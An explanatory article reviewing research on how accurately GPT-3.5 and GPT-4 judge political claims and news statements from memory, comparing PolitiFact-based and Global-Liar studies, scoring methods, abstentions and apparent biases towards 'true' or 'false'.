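# How well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check factual claims from memory, and what limits them

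## What does it mean for a language model to check a claim from memory?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a prompt by producing a likely next word, then another. Developers train these models on so much writing that the continuations often contain correct facts. When someone asks a model to check a claim from memory, it must judge whether the claim is true without a search engine or documents. It can rely only on its parametric memory, which is the information stored during training in its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output.

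Language models are attractive for fact-checking because they answer in seconds, while a professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim, as Quelle and Bovet (2023) point out in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on American political claims that the website PolitiFact had already rated. Working from memory, GPT-3.5 correctly classified about 63% of the claims as true or false, and GPT-4 about 75%. The significance of those percentages depends on how the test works and how the researchers scored it.

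### One claim, start to finish

Quelle and Bovet illustrate their method with a viral image's claim that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in the Nevada Democratic caucuses. The image circulated in March 2020, two weeks after the caucuses.

Each model checked statements under two conditions. In the memory-only condition, the model received each statement, the name of whoever made it and the date. Its verdict had to be one of PolitiFact's six labels (from "true" down to "pants-fire") or "uncertain". A model that answers "uncertain" abstains from giving a truth label.

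Researchers have several names for this set-up, including "no-context", "closed-book" and "zero-shot". "Zero-shot" can mislead, because a zero-shot result comes from memory alone only if the model has no search tool. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any prompt that contains only the claim and its speaker, and some of the models tested this way could still search the web.

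In the other condition, Quelle and Bovet let the model search Google, and they print the prompt they used there for the Sanders claim. It tells the model that it is a fact-checking expert, gives the claim, its source and its date, and asks for a verdict with a reason. The model searched for "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count" and received previews of ten web pages, including the Washington Post's results page, which put Sanders at 6,788, or 46.8%. The model answered "False" and cited the Post.

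Without the search, the figure of 6,788 isn't in the prompt. The model can still answer "false" if its parameters retain some trace of the Nevada count from training. It can also guess, because a tiny total looks odd for a state Sanders won easily, and viral images with suspiciously exact numbers are often wrong. PolitiFact's own article on the image may also have been in the training text, a problem known as leakage. The scorer marks "false" correct however the model reached it.

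### Where the memory comes from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a document. The documents came from public sources, such as the internet, and from licensed data. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how it built the dataset, but the general training procedure is standard. The model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

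A language model can predict many tokens from grammar alone, but not the next word in "Thomas Jefferson founded the University of ...", where Oxford or Chicago would be just as grammatical. It can predict "Virginia" reliably only if its parameters connect that word with Jefferson and the founding of a university. Training strengthens this connection whenever similar sentences appear. Nobody enters the fact as a record, and training keeps no index of which document it came from. Training also has no separate signal for whether a sentence is true, so a falsehood that thousands of people repeat affects the parameters too.

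A language model's parameters stay fixed after training. When a user submits a claim, the program converts the prompt into numbers, runs them through the network's layers, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It never opens a file or consults a source. A verdict of "false" therefore means that "false" was a probable continuation of that prompt. The model generates any reason for its verdict in the same way, so the reason is not evidence that it checked the claim.

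OpenAI then trained both models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. This apparently doesn't change what a model knows very much. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training.

The results were different on TruthfulQA, a test that sets true statements against wrong ones that sound familiar. The untuned GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but tuning with feedback improved it a lot. The tuned model no longer chose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. When asked about a guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor, though, it still chose Presley instead of Perkins. Together, the two results may mean that feedback mostly changes which of several associations the model uses in its answer,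 and adds few new ones.

Before feedback, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Feedback made its calibration clearly worse, at least on the exam questions OpenAI used to measure it. This is a problem for fact-checking, where a model's stated uncertainty should reflect its actual chance of error.

### The idea before ChatGPT

Automated fact-checking had mostly relied on outside evidence rather than memory. In 2018 Thorne and colleagues released FEVER, a large set of human-written claims that programs had to mark as supported or refuted using passages from Wikipedia. Systems usually began with retrieval, which means finding relevant outside text, and then compared the claim with what they had found. *Artefact Retrieval* (2022), an overview of language models with access to outside knowledge, describes one such system, FAKTA.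 It reduces a claim to its verbs, nouns, adjectives and names, uses these as a search query, and loosens the query if it returns nothing. According to the overview, the great advantage of this approach is explainability, since a reader can inspect the documents.

*Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (2020), by Lee and colleagues, replaced the documents with the memory of BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks. Two people with a background in language processing first tried the idea by hand on 50 FEVER claims. They hid a word in each claim, such as "Virginia" in "Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring", and took BERT's top guess. They counted the claim as supported if the guess matched the hidden word and as refuted if it didn't. The researchers then automated the procedure across FEVER, always hiding the last word.

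They concluded that the approach was feasible, given good ways to choose the blank and judge the result. Both conditions are hard to meet. Many blanks have more than one true filling, so a sensible guess can "refute" a true claim, and hiding "Virginia" doesn't check "after retiring". Two years later, *CoVERT* (2022), a collection of fact-checked tweets about COVID-19, included a rebuilt version of the pipeline to test whether BERT's completions could replace real evidence. Chat models made the blanks unnecessary because a user can ask them about the whole claim.

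### The two models

GPT-3.5 is the model family behind the first versions of ChatGPT. According to endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks software lifetimes, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 on 14 March. All paying developers got access to GPT-4 that July, when OpenAI published *GPT-4 API general availability*. GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. GPT-4 also beat the latest GPT-3.5 by 19 percentage points on an internal set of factual questions designed to trip models up.

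Quelle and Bovet give September 2021 as the training cutoff of both models, meaning that the training text contains little or nothing from after that date. OpenAI says that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends there, but that training also included a small amount of later material, some of it during the feedback stage. PolitiFact claims from 2022 are therefore mostly outside what the models could have read. Whether accuracy drops for such claims is a separate question.

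The name "GPT-4" also covers several versions of the model. OpenAI released each model as a series of snapshots, which are frozen versions with the month and day in their names. For example, gpt-4-0314 is GPT-4 as of 14 March 2023. Two snapshots can answer the same prompt differently, so if a paper reports only "GPT-4", readers can't tell which version produced its results.

Nobody can now settle such doubts simply by rerunning the tests. OpenAI shut down the first two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots in September 2024 and gpt-4-0314 in March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It scheduled gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the versions that the names "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" then pointed to, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By late November, endoflife.date listed both models as ended on that date, and they no longer appeared in OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says some developers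 may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but everyone else has to rely on the published results.

### PolitiFact's six labels

PolitiFact started in 2007 and won a Pulitzer Prize in 2009. Its staff rate statements by politicians, parties and commentators, and increasingly they also rate anonymous social media posts. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines the rating scale roughly as follows. The right-hand column shows how Quelle and Bovet divide the scale when they need only two categories.

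| Label | Meaning | Side |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | true |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | true |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context | true |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression | false |
| False | Not accurate | false |
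| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well | false |

PolitiFact's older ratings use "Barely True" for what is now "Mostly False", as an earlier version of its rules shows. A writer researches each claim and recommends a label, and a panel of at least three editors decides the rating.

Pants on Fire differs from False only in that the claim is also ridiculous, so a model could know everything relevant about a claim and still choose the wrong label. PolitiFact also rules on the information available when the speaker made the statement, whereas a model may have been trained on years of later reporting. Adair grants that reasonable people can disagree with a ruling. It is safest to describe the task as DeVerna and colleagues do, as a test of how well a model reproduces the labels that professional fact-checkers assigned.

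PolitiFact's staff look for statements that are checkable and significant, that others are likely to repeat, and that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. The claims are therefore not a random sample of political speech either. The share of false claims in the archive reflects the staff's choices and directly affects the scores.

### How to score a verdict

A verdict is correct under six-way scoring only if it matches PolitiFact's exact label, while under two-way scoring it just has to be on the same side of the table above as that label.

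Two of Quelle and Bovet's examples show the difference between two-way and six-way scoring. Both come from runs with Google, but the scoring is the same. A viral image claimed that Donald Trump's limousine driver did burnouts to entertain the crowd at the Daytona 500. The model answered "false" and PolitiFact had rated the claim Pants on Fire, so the answer was right under two-way scoring but wrong under six-way scoring. In the other example, Trump said that the Obama administration had given Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The model called this half-true and PolitiFact had rated it Mostly False. These labels are adjacent, but two-way scoring counts the first as true and the second as false, so the answer was wrong under both methods.

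Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It is easy to inflate because it depends on the base rate, the share of claims in the test that are false (or true). If eight out of ten claims are false, a model that answers "false" every time scores 80% without assessing any of them. A model that correctly labels both true claims and six of the eight false ones also scores 80%.

Precision and recall distinguish the two. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

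| | Always "false" | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| "False": precision, recall, F1 | 0.80, 1.00, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.75, 0.86 |
| "True": precision, recall, F1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

(The first model never answers "true", so its precision for that label is strictly speaking undefined. The usual convention is to count it as zero.)

Abstentions are hard to score against PolitiFact's verdicts because PolitiFact has no "uncertain" label. An abstention can never match, so researchers have to decide whether to count it as an error or exclude it. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information", but they leave that label out of the macro average and report separately how often each model used it.

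Researchers can also deal with the base rate when they choose the claims. DeVerna and colleagues sampled half of each year's PolitiFact claims, which roughly preserves the archive's mix of labels, and they report macro F1. Quelle and Bovet instead took 500 claims for each of the six labels, 3,000 in all, from a collection of 21,152. In their sample, a model that always answered "false" would have an accuracy of 50% with two labels and about 17% with six.

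## How accurate were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political claims?

In tests from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5 mostly scored between 60% and 70% when it only had to judge whether a political claim was true or false. GPT-4 scored between 70% and 82%. When the models had to give PolitiFact's exact label, neither reached 40%. One study, however, concluded that ChatGPT was often only slightly better than a random guess. Much of the disagreement comes from which claims the studies used and how they handled answers such as "uncertain".

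### An early test on the PolitiFact archive

Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo gave PolitiFact claims to ChatGPT in 2023 and compared its verdicts with PolitiFact's. Their prompt, reproduced in *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li, 2023), asks the model to fact-check a claim and to "use clear language such as 'true' and 'false', and avoid negations". It doesn't give the claim's speaker or date, or offer "uncertain" as an answer.

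Later papers disagree about the result. Some say that ChatGPT got 72% of 12,000 claims right, while Vziatysheva and Makhortykh (2024), in *Take (No) Chances*, report about 69% of 21,152 claims and name the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The preprint probably changed, since Chakraborty and colleagues list it under a title that includes "72% of 12,000 verified claims", while Quelle and Bovet cite it as *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*. The archive that Quelle and Bovet sampled contains exactly 21,152 claims, so Hoes and her colleagues probably tested part of it first and then all of it.

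According to *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), Hoes and her colleagues found that ChatGPT was most accurate on claims from blogs (77.7%) and least accurate on claims from campaigns (64.0%). The gap may have little to do with ChatGPT's knowledge of either source. Claims from blogs would be easier to check if more of them were blatant falsehoods and more of the campaign claims were half-truths.

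Chakraborty and colleagues tried the same prompt on FEVER, the set of claims based on Wikipedia, with a GPT-3.5 Turbo model from March 2023. The model was right on 80% of the claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. That is roughly ten percentage points better than on PolitiFact, which makes sense because encyclopaedic claims are usually more clear-cut than political ones.

They also wrote three prompts of their own, and accuracy depended heavily on the wording. A bare request to choose between "support", "refute" and "not enough information" scored only 55% on the same claims. The best prompt, which told the model to write five questions about the claim, answer them and then give a verdict, scored 86%. Comparing the bare request with the true/false prompt is a little unfair, because only the bare request offers "not enough information", which is automatically wrong for a claim with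 a clear verdict. But the best prompt also offered that option and still beat the true/false prompt.

Even then, the model often produced the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. One claim said that the film *Heaven Can Wait* came out after *Here Comes Mr. Jordan*. The model dated the first film to 1943 and the second to 1941, but still rejected the claim. Chakraborty and colleagues examined 200 errors made with their best prompt. In 48% of them, the model had answered its own five questions correctly and still reached the wrong verdict. Factual errors in those answers accounted for only 16%.

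### Quelle and Bovet's 3,000 claims

Quelle and Bovet (2024), which appeared as a preprint in October 2023, tested both models on the same claims, making it the most direct comparison on PolitiFact data. The claims date from 2007 to 2022 and are equally divided among the six labels. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the memory-only condition. The last two rows are calculated values, the plain average of each column and the expected score from picking labels at random with equal probability.

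| PolitiFact's label | GPT-3.5, two-way | GPT-4, two-way | GPT-3.5, six-way | GPT-4, six-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 49.11 | 71.30 | 37.05 | 22.22 |
| Mostly True | 42.35 | 79.29 | 9.41 | 59.91 |
| Half True | 36.16 | 51.90 | 2.75 | 11.58 |
| Mostly False | 79.64 | 68.70 | 8.82 | 50.00 |
| False | 81.63 | 88.08 | 64.17 | 47.49 |
| Pants on Fire | 92.19 | 91.80 | 25.81 | 28.94 |
| Average | 63.5 | 75.2 | 24.7 | 36.7 |
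| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Under two-way scoring, GPT-4's lead of almost 12 points over GPT-3.5 comes entirely from claims on the true side, where it averages 67.5% accuracy against 42.5% for GPT-3.5. On the false side, GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead, with 84.5% against 82.9%, because it did better on Mostly False claims.

Half True is the hardest label for both models. GPT-4 put these claims on the correct side of the true/false divide about half the time, and GPT-3.5 did worse. Quelle and Bovet point out that such claims contain both truth and falsehood. The label is also next to the boundary between true and false, so a model that rates a Half True claim slightly too false gets it wrong under both scoring methods.

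Both models scored poorly on the six-way labels, GPT-3.5 at 24.7% and GPT-4 at 36.7%. A program that chose the right side as often as GPT-3.5 did, then picked one of the three labels on that side at random, would match PolitiFact's exact label about 21% of the time. GPT-3.5 did only three or four points better than that, so it could hardly distinguish degrees of truth. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 25%, and GPT-4 beat that by more than 11 points, so it could to some extent distinguish labels such as True and Mostly True, though not reliably.

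GPT-3.5's best six-way score, 64% on claims labelled False, is less impressive because the model gave that answer so often. Quelle and Bovet report that it predicted "false" in 58.2% of cases. That figure must refer to the single label, because the two-way scores imply that about 71% of its verdicts fell on the false side. Only one claim in six was labelled False, so when GPT-3.5 answered "false", PolitiFact's label was exactly False less than one time in five.

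#### The missing answers

Quelle and Bovet let the models answer "uncertain" but don't state how they scored that answer. They must have left some answers out of the totals, because they report a score of 92.19%. If all 500 claims per label counted, each would be worth 0.2 percentage points, and that score would be impossible.

The number of claims left out of GPT-3.5's scores can be roughly estimated from its percentages. Its two-way and six-way percentages both fit totals of 425 to 461 answers per label. For Pants on Fire, for example, 425 correct answers out of 461 gives 92.19%, and 119 out of 461 gives 25.81%. If these totals are right, about 350 of the 3,000 claims were left out, presumably because GPT-3.5 answered "uncertain" or gave no usable verdict. Counting all of them as errors would lower its two-way accuracy from about 64% to about 57%. The same method doesn't work for GPT-4,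 because no total up to 500 fits both of its Pants on Fire percentages.

The even split between true and false claims also affects the scores. GPT-3.5 was right twice as often on false claims as on true ones, so its overall score rises with the share of false claims. If 60% of the claims had been false instead of 50%, it would have scored about 68%. GPT-4 would have gained less, and its lead would have shrunk from 12 points to 9. This could account for some of the gap between GPT-3.5's 63.5% here and the 69% that Hoes and her colleagues obtained on the full archive, where the labels aren't equally common.

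#### Other six-way results

Two other tests used LIAR, an older collection of PolitiFact claims, and found similarly low accuracy when the models had to choose among six labels. *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a research journalist and gave it PolitiFact's definitions of the labels. The model chose the correct label for 26.6% of the claims.

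The other, *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024), tested an alternative to asking for PolitiFact's labels directly. The researchers asked a GPT model for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100 and divided that range into six equal bands. Accuracy was 28.6% six-way and 67.0% two-way, slightly better than the 26.6% and 65.5% from asking for the labels. The paper suggests that the six labels may be too subjective, which fits with Adair's remark that reasonable people can disagree about a ruling. If so, some errors are unavoidable for any model that hasn't seen the ruling itself.

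### True and false news from six regions

PolitiFact covers American politics, and its archive has been on the web for years. In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) built a broader and more balanced test set of 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions. Half are true and half are false, and half date from before the models' training cutoff in September 2021.

Mirza and colleagues took the false statements from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, keeping only those that make sense without a picture or video. They took the true statements from leading newspapers in each region. Fact-checkers had not necessarily doubted these, an important difference from PolitiFact, where even the true claims were questionable enough for someone to investigate.

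Mirza and colleagues told the models to act as a professional fact-checker with over ten years' experience and to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" without explanation. They submitted each statement five times and used the most common answer. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. At that setting the models answered so consistently that the repetition made almost no difference to accuracy.

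An "unclear" verdict counted as wrong. On the 300 statements from before the cutoff, these were the results for the four main snapshots:

| Snapshot | Correct | "Unclear" | Wrong side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 202 | 66 | 32 | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 66.6% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 245 | 28 | 27 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 224 | 54 | 22 | 74.6% |

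GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both March and June, but the June version of GPT-4 got 21 fewer statements right than the March version. It also gave fewer wrong verdicts, while the number of "unclear" verdicts almost doubled. Among the statements that received a definite verdict, the June version was right 91% of the time and the March version 90%. Mirza and colleagues take the drop in correct verdicts as evidence that newer versions aren't always more factual, but OpenAI's update apparently made GPT-4 more likely to answer "unclear" rather than more likely to be wrong, at least on this set.

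Two GPT-4 snapshots released three months apart differ by 7 points under this scoring, more than half of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in Quelle and Bovet's test, so the snapshot matters when comparing studies of "GPT-4".

Mirza and colleagues paid $435 for their queries to GPT-4, the better model, and $33 for a similar number of GPT-3.5 queries.

### Smaller tests of chatbots

In 2023, Kevin Matthe Caramancion tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI on 100 news items that fact-checkers had already assessed. Quelle and Bovet report scores of around 64% to 71%, with GPT-4 the highest. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh give the average as 65.25%, which means the other three averaged about 63%. Bing AI could search the web, so its score doesn't measure memory alone.

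With only 100 items, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about nine points either way from sampling alone. The result is consistent with the larger tests but wouldn't establish GPT-4's advantage on its own.

*In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), which covered five political topics, reported better results for ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified English statements as true, false or borderline 79% of the time, compared with 66% for Bing Chat. Choosing among three answers should be harder than choosing between two, so ChatGPT's better results probably reflect the statements the researchers chose.

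Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which statements are tested. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh asked five other language models about three very similar claims on foreigners and unemployment in Switzerland. The models were right 100% of the time on one false claim, 71% on the other and 10% on the true one, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Larger test sets average out such extremes, but a model with a good overall score can still get some claims wrong every time.

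### The study that found little better than guessing

Węcel, Sawiński and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence—friend or foe in fake news campaigns*, were much more pessimistic. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was in many cases only slightly better than a random guess. They tested it on 795 claims, about half of them in Polish, and submitted each claim with six different prompts, which produced 4,770 answers.

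Much of the result is due to the labels. Węcel and colleagues collected verdicts from ten fact-checking organisations and sorted them into "true", "false", "partially false" and "no evidence". They put anything ambiguous, including claims rated mostly true, into "partially false", which they then merged with "false". A claim that PolitiFact rated Mostly True therefore counts as false in this study but as true in Quelle and Bovet's.

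Węcel and colleagues gave a quarter of the claims the label "no evidence", which meant that the fact-checkers had reached no clear-cut decision. This label is a strange test of recall, because to get such a claim right, the model had to predict that professionals would investigate it and fail to settle it.

How often the model answered "no evidence" depended heavily on the prompt. It gave that answer 58 times with a short prompt that began by telling it that it was a fact-checker, and 257 times with one that gave the claim first, then its speaker, date and country of origin, and the instruction last. The model correctly identified only 12% of the "no evidence" claims with the first prompt and 43% with the second, but with the second it also answered "no evidence" for many claims that had a clear verdict. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed at around 50% to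 54% with all six prompts.

A program that always answered "false" would score 50% on this sample, so the model's 53% looks very poor. Węcel and colleagues therefore preferred balanced accuracy, the average of the model's recall on each label. GPT-3.5 scored 48% on this measure, and 53% on the English claims. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33%, so GPT-3.5's result is weak, but "slightly better than a random guess" is too harsh a description.

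Their published counts also allow the "no evidence" claims to be excluded, which leaves 595 claims with a true or false verdict, or 3,570 answers across the six prompts. GPT-3.5 answered true or false in 3,021 of them and was right in 2,189, or 72%. Counting its "no evidence" answers as errors lowers its accuracy to 61%. Both figures are in line with the other studies.

Two thirds of those 595 claims were on the false side, so a program that always answered "false" would score 66%. GPT-3.5's definite verdicts were only about six points more accurate.

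### The scores on a common footing

The studies' results look more similar, and their remaining differences are easier to explain, when abstentions are scored the same way. The figures below are calculations from the published results. For Quelle and Bovet, the GPT-3.5 figure that counts abstentions as wrong uses the reconstructed totals above.

| Study and model | Abstentions left out | Abstentions counted as wrong |
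|---|---|---|
| Quelle and Bovet, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 57% |
| Węcel and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 61% |
| Mirza and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, March | 86% | 67% |
| Mirza and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | 83% | 67% |
| Mirza and colleagues, GPT-4, March | 90% | 82% |
| Mirza and colleagues, GPT-4, June | 91% | 75% |

How researchers treat abstentions can change a score by almost 20 points, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in any of these tests. Leaving abstentions out measures how far a user can trust the verdicts the model gives, while counting them as wrong measures the share of all claims it gets right, so neither treatment is simply correct.

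Even when both scores leave out abstentions, GPT-3.5 does far better on Mirza and colleagues' statements than on PolitiFact's. This is probably partly because of the true statements, many of which Mirza and colleagues suspect were already in the training text, since they came from prominent newspapers. Another possible reason is that their set has only plainly true or false statements. Dropping Half True and Mostly False from Quelle and Bovet's table raises GPT-4's average from 75% to 83%, so ambiguous claims do seem to have lowered its score. GPT-3.5 rises only from 64% to 66%, because it also missed more than half of the claims labelled True or Mostly True.

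GPT-4 was more accurate overall than GPT-3.5 in all three studies that compared them. It led by about 12 points in Quelle and Bovet's test and by 8 to 14 points in Mirza and colleagues', depending on the snapshot. It did not lead on some individual labels, such as Mostly False.

A model that is 75% accurate on a balanced set of claims could help a newsroom decide which of several hundred claims to look at first, where an occasional mistake does little harm. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether one particular claim is true, because one verdict in four is wrong. Quelle and Bovet likewise concluded that the models couldn't replace human fact-checkers, but could help with content moderation and speed up fact-checking.

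## Why does one study find the models biased towards false and another towards true?

GPT-3.5 scored 63.5% in Quelle and Bovet's test, and its March 2023 snapshot scored 67.3% in the test by Mirza and colleagues. The scores are close, but GPT-3.5 did worse on true claims in the first test and on false ones in the second. On Quelle and Bovet's PolitiFact claims, it was right about 84% of the time for claims on the false side and 43% of the time for those on the true side. On the news statements in Global-Liar, the test set that Mirza and colleagues built, it was right on 41% of the false statements and 94% of the true ones.

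GPT-3.5 rejected too many claims in the first study and accepted too many in the second. Both test sets were half true and half false, so a different mix of true and false claims can't explain the difference.

Quelle and Bovet suggest that it may be inherently harder to confirm a truth than to spot a falsehood. But that alone doesn't explain why the models didn't struggle with the true statements in Global-Liar.

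The early test by Emma Hoes and her colleagues can't settle which way the models are biased, because later papers report its result in opposite ways. Quelle and Bovet cite it as another case of ChatGPT doing better on false claims, but Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, cite it as showing higher accuracy on true ones.

### Counting the errors in each direction

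Mirza and colleagues tested each snapshot on 150 true and 150 false statements from before the training cutoff. They report how many it called "unclear" and how many it wrongly called true or false, so the rest must be correct. GPT-3.5 of March 2023 called 57 of the false statements "unclear" and 32 true, so it judged 61 correctly. It called 9 of the true statements "unclear" and none false, so it judged 141 correctly. That makes 202 out of 300, which matches the published accuracy of 67.3%.

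| Snapshot | False statements: correct / "unclear" / called true | True statements: correct / "unclear" / called false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 61 / 57 / 32 | 141 / 9 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 66 / 45 / 39 | 134 / 15 / 1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 104 / 19 / 27 | 141 / 9 / 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 117 / 12 / 21 | 107 / 42 / 1 |

GPT-4 shows the same reversal in a milder form. On PolitiFact claims, it got 83% of the false side and 68% of the true side right, but in Global-Liar its March snapshot got 69% of the false statements and 94% of the true ones right. The June snapshot got 78% of the false statements and 71% of the true ones right, which suggests a slight bias towards false, as on PolitiFact. Yet 21 of its 22 wrong verdicts were false statements that it called true.

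### Does the scoring explain it?

Mirza and colleagues counted "unclear" answers as wrong, while Quelle and Bovet apparently left abstentions out. This difference matters a great deal for GPT-3.5 on Global-Liar, because the model called most of the false statements it missed "unclear" rather than true.

The reconstructed totals for GPT-3.5 on PolitiFact make the two tests comparable. If these totals are right, GPT-3.5's PolitiFact scores leave out 156 claims on the false side and 190 on the true side. The table gives the share of correct verdicts under both treatments. It omits GPT-4 on PolitiFact because there are no such totals for it.

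| Test and model | Abstentions left out: false / true | Abstentions counted as wrong: false / true |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GPT-3.5 | 84% / 43% | 76% / 37% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-3.5, March | 66% / 100% | 41% / 94% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-4, March | 79% / 100% | 69% / 94% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-4, June | 85% / 99% | 78% / 71% |

GPT-3.5's bias reverses between the two studies whichever way abstentions are scored, though the scoring exaggerates the reversal. For the June snapshot of GPT-4, which way the model seems to lean depends only on how abstentions are scored.

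PolitiFact's in-between labels don't explain the reversal either. Global-Liar has no half-truths, so the fairest comparison uses only PolitiFact's clearest labels. Even on those, both models did much better on false claims than on true ones. On average, GPT-3.5 was right on 49% of the claims labelled True and 87% of those labelled False or Pants on Fire. GPT-4's figures were 71% and 90%.

### The true statements

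The remaining explanation is the statements themselves. Even PolitiFact's true claims tend to sound doubtful. In 2014, for instance, Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer US companies. PolitiFact rated this True because both had overseas parent companies. One of Quelle and Bovet's models answered "false" even with access to Google search, on the grounds that both were still American companies under new owners.

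The newspaper statements in Global-Liar, by contrast, are claims hardly anyone would dispute, such as that a lecturer at the University of Lagos had published a novel or that Google had released an Arabic version of a reading app for children. A model might accept them because it has memorized the report or because they sound like ordinary news. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of March labeled none of the 150 statements false.

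A third test helps to separate these two possibilities. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked ChatGPT about 40 real headlines on American politics in January 2023, when it ran on a version of GPT-3.5. The 20 true headlines came from mainstream outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News. If a newspaper's style were enough, ChatGPT should have accepted most of them. These were its verdicts:

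| Headlines | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT leaned towards false here, as it did on PolitiFact claims. One likely reason is that all 20 true headlines date from between 16 August and 3 September 2022, about a year after the training cutoff. Its training data could hardly have covered the events, and in some cases it treated missing information as evidence against the headline. When asked about a request to delay a merger with Donald Trump's media company, it replied that it had no information about the acquiring company and that Trump was not involved in any media company. The researchers coded that answer as "false".

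The comparison is imperfect because the prompts and topics also differ, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 reliably accepts true news only if the news is familiar, not just respectable.

### The false statements

The false statements differ at least as much. PolitiFact's Pants on Fire claims are ridiculous by definition, and GPT-3.5 got 92% of them right. DeVerna and colleagues' false headlines are more extreme still. Most come from websites that describe their own content as satire or fiction. One was "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers", and ChatGPT replied that the founding fathers were dead and couldn't be sued. A model can reject a headline like that without remembering a particular news story.

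Mirza and colleagues' false statements are often much more mundane. All five model versions they tested accepted false reports that the head of the World Health Organization had said he had COVID-19 and that Vladimir Putin had backed Ethiopia in a dispute over its dam on the Nile. Either event could easily have happened, so recognising the reports as false requires knowledge of what actually happened.

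But plausibility doesn't explain every error. All five versions also accepted the claim that the coronavirus had never been detected in Beijing or Shanghai, which contradicts extensive reporting. Mirza and colleagues list only nine statements that every version got wrong, too few to show how common such errors are.

### The speaker and the date

Quelle and Bovet gave the models the speaker and date of each claim, while Mirza and colleagues gave only the statement. A speaker's name can hint at the verdict. For example, PolitiFact's records name "Viral image" as the speaker for the claim about Trump's limousine driver doing burnouts, and a model could reasonably take that name as a sign that the claim is false. Such hints may explain part of the lean towards "false" on PolitiFact claims.

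However, ChatGPT still leaned towards false when DeVerna and colleagues left out the publisher and the date. They introduced each headline with "I saw something today that claimed", then asked whether it was likely to be true. That wording may sound a little sceptical, but it gives no clue about who made the claim.

In 2024 the same researchers tried other prompts on the same 40 headlines. When they allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, GPT-3.5 answered "false" for 31 headlines, of which 18 were false and 13 were true. When they also asked for a reason, it answered "false" for 30. The model leaned towards false on these headlines even when it couldn't abstain.

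The choice of claims is the most convincing explanation for the reversal. GPT-3.5 appears biased towards false when the true claims are disputed or unfamiliar and many of the false ones are absurd, and biased towards true when the true claims are familiar news and the false ones could pass for news. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving the models the same claims with and without the speaker. None of the three studies did this, so each reported bias is best read as a description of how a model judged a particular set of claims.

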